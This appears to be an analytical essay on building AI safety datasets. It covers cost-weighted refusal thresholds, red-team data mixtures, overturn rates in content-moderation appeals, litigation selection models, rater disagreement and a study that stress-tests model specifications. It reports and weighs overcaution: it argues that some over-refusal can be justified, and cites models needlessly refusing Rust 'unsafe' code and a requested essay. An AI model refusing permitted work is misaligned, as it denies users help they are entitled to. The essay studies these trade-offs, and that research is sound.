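Defenders of red-team data can argue that matching the population is the wrong goal, because random sampling seldom finds the rarest harms and a missed harm can do far more damage than a wrong refusal. If so, the goal should be to minimize cost-weighted risk, which weights each kind of error by the damage it does.

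If a missed harm is c times as bad as a wrong refusal, refusing is better than answering whenever the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + c). Requests with the trait have a 2.9% probability of harm, so refusing them is better if c is above 33. The table gives the total loss per million requests, counting each wrong refusal as 1.

| Rule | Missed harms | Wrong refusals | Cost if c = 10 | Cost if c = 100 | Cost if c = 5,000 |
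|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Refuse requests with the trait | 400 | 19,980 | 23,980 | 59,980 | 2,019,980 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 |

Röttger and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They consider some over-refusal reasonable if it makes the model much safer, because over-refusal makes a model less useful but doesn't obviously cause harm. For instance, refusing unsafe requests that claim a fictional setting prevents an easy way of bypassing the safeguards.

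Ziegler and colleagues chose such a trade-off on purpose. Their classifier blocked any continuation with a score above about 0.18%. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this would treat a missed injury as about 550 times as bad as a wrongly blocked sentence. The strict threshold was workable because the story generator could write another sentence. Judges comparing filtered and unfiltered stories preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, with 50% meaning no difference. Wrong refusals are worse for a chatbot's users because the chatbot can't replace their harmless question with another one.

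The argument justifies a high cost ratio, but developers often set that ratio by accident when they choose how much red-team data to train on. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in the population, a training set with 9,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts multiplies the odds of harm by about 9,000. Training on it without correction is equivalent to setting c at about 9,000, high enough that the model would refuse everything in the table. By the same arithmetic, the mixtures of Bianchi and colleagues correspond to c = 5 with 100 safety examples and c = 100 with 2,000. At about 670 examples, c passes 33 and the model should begin refusing requests with the trait.

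A team can instead choose c openly and apply it to accurate probabilities, which requires knowing how often real requests with the trait are harmful. Red-team prompts are a poor guide to this rate. If red-teamers used the trait in 60% of their harmful prompts but real users with harmful aims used it in only 20%, a request with the trait would be harmful 1% of the time instead of 2.9%, and refusing would be worthwhile only if c were above 100. The team can estimate the true rate from a random audit sample, which consists of real requests drawn at random and labeled regardless of the model's output. Sampling only from requests with the trait reduces the number of labels needed. Among 3,000 such requests, about 87 would be harmful at a rate of 2.9% and about 30 at 1%, a large enough difference to distinguish the two rates.

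## What to expect from safety datasets built from disputed decisions

Safety teams also learn from disputed cases, such as a removed post whose author appealed or a chatbot reply that raters disagreed about. A dispute is a sign that the right answer was in doubt, so choosing disputed cases is like choosing the cases a classifier is least certain about. But people also contest decisions that hurt them, even when the right answer was clear. And they often know things the first reviewer didn't, so they are more likely to contest wrong decisions than right ones.

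### Where the disputes come from

The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that in February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules. The Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions, received 558,235 appeals that year and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). A third of the appeals to the Board came from the United States and Canada, and 3% came from sub-Saharan Africa.

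In the European Union, users can also turn to Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes under the Digital Services Act, though its decisions don't bind the platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and shows that the stakes affect which decisions users dispute. Disputes about suspended accounts quickly became the largest category after the Centre began accepting them in June 2025. Yet it overturned only about 35% of the suspensions it could review, compared with 52% of removed posts and 63% of posts that platforms had left up. The 35% is a rough figure because the Centre had reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions.

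Other disputes arise during labeling, when people rate the same item differently or models respond differently to the same request. Some researchers deliberately collect hard cases. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng and colleagues describe a process in which domain experts, the public and language models assemble precedents to guide an AI system's behavior. They meant it to complement the written principles that some developers train their models on. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) traces this approach to the common law and moral philosophy. Supporters of the approach argue that people can often agree on what to do in a particular case when they can't agree on a general principle.

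These sources skew a dataset in different ways. Raters and models judge only the item itself, so choosing items they disagree on mostly changes the mix of inputs, as uncertainty sampling does. An author who appeals a removal, however, may know that the post was a joke or a quotation. Among posts that look the same to a classifier, mistaken removals are therefore more likely than correct ones to enter the dataset, which shifts the label odds, as hard-example mining does.

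### What an overturn rate measures

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. People appeal 20% of the wrong decisions and 0.5% of the right ones. A panel then chooses to hear 60% of the appeals against wrong decisions and 5% of those against right ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
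| Appealed | 2,000 | 4,950 | 29% |
| Heard by the panel | 1,200 | 248 | 83% |

If the panel always rules correctly, it overturns 83% of the decisions it hears, although the platform was right 99% of the time. Across all decisions, the odds of error are 1 to 99. Wrong decisions are 40 times as likely as right ones to be appealed, and appeals against them are 12 times as likely to be heard, so the odds of error among the decisions the panel hears are 480 to 99.

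A much worse platform can have the same overturn rate. If 5% of the decisions were wrong and people appealed at the same rates, a panel that took 26% of the appeals against right decisions, instead of 5%, would also overturn 83%. A change in the overturn rate over time is evidence about the platform only if appellants and the panel keep behaving the same way. In that case, halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% would lower the overturn rate from 83% to 71%.

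The Oversight Board's published overturn rates are similar to the one in this example. It overturned 14 of the 20 decisions it reviewed in 2021, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s ‘high error rate’ concerns oversight body* (2022). For 2022, Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Supreme Court Receives an Appeal Every 24 Seconds* gives a rate of 75% in 12 cases, drawn from nearly 1.3 million appeals. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) gives a rate of 90% for 2023, and Social Media Today counts 53 decisions that year, from almost 400,000 appeals.

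The Oversight Board doesn't choose its cases at random. Under its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024), it looks for cases that could set precedents, matter to public discourse and affect many people. The document also lists priorities such as elections, armed conflict and automated enforcement. One criterion in the Board's early slides was strong disagreement over whether a post should stay up.

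Some of the Oversight Board's cases are reversals by definition. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines a summary decision as one where Meta reverses its original decision after the Board has picked the case, and the Board then analyzes that original decision. The Board introduced summary decisions in 2023, and they made up 31 of its 65 decisions in 2024. If the Board counts them as overturned, this new category alone could explain part of the rise in the overturn rate to 90%.

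Appeals Centre Europe doesn't pick cases for their importance, but its overturn rate still depends on which cases it can review. It made about 10,300 decisions in the year, and in 72% of them the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. It overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases it could review. Counting the default decisions would raise the rate to 88%.

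The overturn rate depends as much on the mix of disputes. About half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and the Centre overturned 70% of those decisions. Without those cases, the overall rate would be 48% instead of 59%. The number of such reports depends partly on who organizes them, and the Centre attributes its busiest month to strong engagement from user groups.

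Disputes are still a good way to locate particular faults, which doesn't require knowing what share of all decisions are wrong. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have found to break its rules, and its systems automatically remove every new copy. When a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, the systems removed copies of it too. The Oversight Board urged Meta to recheck images whose removal users often appealed successfully, and Meta now has a system that monitors for spikes in wrongful matches.

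### Do disputed cases split evenly?

Legal scholars have studied a similar selection problem for four decades, because most disputes never reach trial. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, and that under certain conditions plaintiffs will win about half of them regardless of the legal standard. Klerman and Lee (2025) set out the model behind this claim in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

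Each dispute is a point on a line, and the legal standard is another point. The plaintiff wins every case to the right of the standard. Both sides know where the standard is, but each can only estimate the position of the case, with some random error. From its estimate, each side calculates the probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial if

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of that probability, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake. If the gap is smaller than this, some settlement suits both sides better than a trial.

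Suppose the judgment J is $100,000 and a trial costs $20,000 more than a settlement. The case then goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation to the left, their estimates are 50% and 16%, and the case goes to trial. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations to the left and the defendant three, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, and the case settles. A one-standard-deviation disagreement therefore leads to a trial only near the standard. As both sides get better at predicting, the cases that still go to trial lie closer to the standard, with about as many on one side of it as on the other.

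The prediction that plaintiffs win about half of trials is much less secure than the claim that tried cases are a selected sample. *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell, 1996) showed that plaintiffs can win any share of trials in a simple and widely used model of litigation, in which one side knows more than the other. That share also doesn't determine how often plaintiffs would have won the cases that settled. Suppose 60 of 100 defendants know they have a 90% chance of losing and 40 know they have a 20% chance. The plaintiffs can't tell them apart and offer a settlement that only the first group accepts. Plaintiffs then win 20% of the trials, although they would have won 62% if every case had been tried. Gelbach (2016) found that Shavell's result holds in general, even when both sides' predictions are highly accurate.

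Klerman and Lee's review of the evidence supports the idea that cases that go to trial are a selected sample, but not that they have a fixed win rate. Most studies find win rates other than 50%, though one found rates very close to 50% where few cases went to trial. The direction of the skew also varies. In a study of medical malpractice claims, 10% of the claims that involved a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that involved no error. In thirteenth-century English prosecutions, juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the cases that the parties litigated and only 37% of those they had tried to settle. A study of New York injury cases found almost no selection.

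The argument for an even split doesn't apply well to moderation. A platform and a user whose post it removed don't bargain over a price, and an appeal usually costs the user little, so nothing filters out the clear cases before review. The Appeals Centre's 59% overturn rate is close to half, but the rate varies widely by policy. It overturned 80% of the decisions to leave up reported fraud and scams, but none of the 12 misinformation removals it reviewed.

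### Labels that depend on who gives them

Disputed items get less reliable labels than ordinary ones, even from careful raters. If 95% of raters would call a chatbot's reply unsafe, a majority of three raters will label it unsafe 99% of the time. If 60% would, the majority will label it unsafe only 65% of the time, so a new panel could easily produce the opposite label. A dataset built by selecting for disagreement consists mostly of such items.

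The labels also depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 70% of raters in one country and 30% in another consider a reply unsafe. By majority vote, five raters from the first country will label it unsafe 84% of the time, and five from the second only 16% of the time. Adding raters makes each country's verdict more certain but doesn't bring the two verdicts closer together. A model trained on the first panel's labels will learn a different boundary from one trained on the second's, even though neither panel made a mistake.

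*DICES Dataset* (2023) collects safety ratings of conversations between people and a chatbot from a large, demographically varied group, because earlier safety work had mostly neglected differences between populations. *SimBench* (2025) describes a part of it with 990 adversarial conversations. The 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, with an average of 72 responses to each question. For a reply that divides raters evenly, 72 ratings give an estimate of the share who consider it unsafe with a standard error of about six percentage points, while a single label would be equally likely to be "safe" or "unsafe".

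Few teams can afford 72 ratings per item, so they have to decide which items need several. *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* (Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, 2023) proposes sending extra annotators to the items where the entropy of the model's prediction differs most from the entropy of the annotators' labels. If a model gives a comment a 50% chance of being hateful and annotators are split evenly, both entropies are 1 bit, and more labels would teach the model little. If 95% of the annotators agree while the model is at 50%, the annotators' entropy is 0.29 bits and the model's is 1 bit, so more labels are worthwhile. They are also worthwhile if the model is confident and the annotators are split.

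Ordinary uncertainty sampling would keep choosing the comment that splits annotators evenly, much as it keeps choosing questions that a model can't learn. Across several datasets, Baumler and colleagues' method needed at least 24% fewer annotations on average than the methods they compared it with. Until annotators label an item, a team has to predict how much they will disagree about it. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* adds that for subjective tasks, choosing who labels an item is as important as choosing the item.

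Labels from appeals can also mislead because the panel may have answered a different question from the one the classifier is learning. The Oversight Board restored a post showing the assassination of a mayoral candidate in Mexico because of its news value, even though such posts may break Meta's rules. A classifier that learned from this case that the footage was harmless would be wrong. The rules also change. Meta used to remove posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to refer to people it had designated as dangerous. This word led to more removals than any other until Meta relaxed the rule on the Board's advice in 2024. Labels from before the change would teach a classifier to enforce the old rule.

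### What close cases leave out

A rule fitted to close cases may fail on clear ones, which the dataset lacks. Whether this happens depends on the model and on which features vary among the disputed items.

Suppose every disputed post in a dataset contains a slur, because nobody disputes posts without one. Some of the posts attack a group, and others quote the slur to condemn it. Since every post contains a slur, only whether the slur is quoted helps predict the label. A classifier trained on these posts alone could learn to remove everything that isn't a quotation, including ordinary posts about the weather. More labels from the same source wouldn't correct this, because posts without slurs would never be selected. A language model that starts with general knowledge of the subject is less likely to make this mistake, but the labels wouldn't prevent it.

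A system that decides by analogy with past cases has a similar gap. If its repository holds only hard cases, the closest precedent to an easy request is still a hard case. A chemistry student asking how soap works might be matched with a contested request about corrosive chemicals. Adding easy cases as precedents would fix this with little effort, since they need no debate.

A misspecified model can fail even if it has seen some clear cases. This happened in the four-group example, where labels from group C moved the learner's cut-off away from the best position.

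Close cases are the best ones to label if the model can represent the true relation and the team wants to know where the boundary lies. Suppose each request has a severity score from 0 to 10, and the log-odds that it is harmful are its score minus 5. A logistic regression has to learn the position of the boundary and the slope, which is how quickly the log-odds rise with the score. The table compares three ways of spending 500 labels. A clearly harmless request, with a score of 0, has a 0.7% probability of being harmful, and the last column gives the range in which the model's estimate of that probability would fall 95% of the time.

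| 500 labels | Standard error of the boundary | Standard error of the slope | Estimated chance of harm at score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with scores from 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.03% to 13% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.3% to 1.6% |
| 400 close, 100 spread evenly | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.1% to 3% |

Labeling only close cases gives the most accurate boundary, so the model would decide most requests correctly. But its confidence on clear cases could be off by a factor of about 20 in either direction. With a strict threshold, such as blocking anything with more than a 1% chance of harm, the model might then refuse many plainly harmless requests. Spreading 100 of the 500 labels over the whole range halves the error in the slope and makes the boundary almost no less accurate.

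This calculation assumes that the labels follow the same odds as the population, but appeals break that assumption. In the example with a million decisions, the appeals and the panel multiply the odds of a wrong decision by 480 among cases that look alike, so a model that learned from the panel's rulings would predict that most decisions are wrong.

The randomized study of question writers gives the prediction some indirect support, because models trained only on questions BERT had answered wrong did worse on most outside datasets. But those questions were selected for a model's errors, not for disagreement among people. A direct test would train one copy of a model on disputed decisions and another on the same number of randomly chosen decisions, with the same reviewers labeling both sets, and compare the two copies on decisions that nobody disputed.

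### Scenarios on which models disagree

Disagreement between models is cheap to produce on a large scale. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used it to look for faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They worked in four steps:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models express in real use, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write a request that sets the two values against each other.
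2. They had the models write two more versions of each request, each slanted toward one of the values. After removing refusals and incomplete results, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request.
4. Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it, and each model's answer was scored against that range.

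In one scenario, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Zhang and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores for each of the two values and use the larger one as the disagreement score. If six models score 1 and six score 4, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is their threshold for high disagreement. They liken the method to query by committee, with the models as the committee.

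They then checked whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. Three models acted as judges, and an answer failed if at least two of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 random scenarios from each group.

| | All scenarios | High disagreement among 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
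| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues consider the last row the most important. They argue that if the models give very different answers and none of them complies, the specification itself is probably flawed. Its principles may conflict, such as assuming good intentions and withholding risky information. All five OpenAI models failed together on 9.7% of the scenarios with the highest disagreement and 0.7% of those with the lowest.

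The judges' disagreement complicates this reading. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers. One judge flagged 48%, while the other two each flagged about 36%. If one judge's objection were enough to fail all five answers, the 9.7% would become 49.4%. Ambiguous answers also count as failures, so subjects that the judges find difficult will raise both disagreement and the failure rate, even if the specification is sound.

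Disagreement between models finds faults efficiently. Zhang and colleagues found requests that some models had needlessly refused, including one for Rust code that used the language's "unsafe" feature, a standard programming tool. But the method misses errors that the models share. One scenario had a low disagreement score because all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers consider a violation of OpenAI's rule that models should present any point of view. Truly dangerous requests were also scarce, because the models that wrote the scenarios often refused to produce them.

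The study had a random sample for comparison, which most collections of disputes lack. Without that sample, shown in the first column, nobody could tell whether a failure rate of 5.1% was high. But the sample came from scenarios the researchers built to force a conflict, not from requests that users send.

### Decisions that nobody checks

When a court keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned if released. The data for judging a new decision rule therefore cover only the people the court released. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a system with data collected under the decisions that system is meant to improve. He was commenting on new statistical methods that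 Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for this situation and tested in a criminal justice setting.

Disputed decisions have the same gap, because in most systems nobody reviews a decision that nobody contests. In the million decisions, 993,050 drew no appeal, and 8,000 of those were wrong. If the team knows exactly how the panel chose its cases and weights the results correctly, it can work out that about 2,000 of the 6,950 appealed decisions were wrong. Weighting can't reveal errors in the other decisions, which had no chance of review. If the team treats them as correct, its estimated error rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. A platform could lower this estimate without improving any decisions by making appeals harder. If half as many people appealed, the estimate would fall to 0.1%.

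Unlike the court, a platform can still review decisions that nobody appealed. If reviewers checked 1,000 undisputed decisions drawn at random, they would find about eight wrong ones, an error rate of 0.8% with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The chance that they would find none is about one in 3,000. Adding the wrong decisions from the appeals gives an overall rate of about 1%. This estimate is rough, but precise enough to distinguish 1% from 0.2% or 83%.

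The audit would also give an estimate of how many wrong decisions nobody appeals. Eight errors in 1,000 imply about 8,000 unappealed wrong decisions, four times as many as people did appeal. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 16 errors per 1,000, so the share of wrong decisions that people appeal could be anywhere from about 11% to 36%. A more precise estimate would take several thousand labels.

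Neyman allocation would give about 97% of the audit to undisputed decisions, because they are so numerous. Its standard error is only slightly lower than that of a simple random sample of all the decisions (0.29 points instead of 0.31), so a team that can't easily separate the two groups loses little by sampling from everything. The 1,000 labels would also include more than 900 clear decisions, which are absent from the training data of a classifier trained only on disputes.

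The same reviewers should judge the audited and the appealed decisions by the same rules. Even then, the audit could underestimate the error rate, because reviewers of an undisputed decision see only the post. People who appeal often add context, as 80% of those who appealed Meta's hateful conduct removals in February 2024 did. Without that context, reviewers may uphold a removal that they would have reversed if the author had told them the post was satire.
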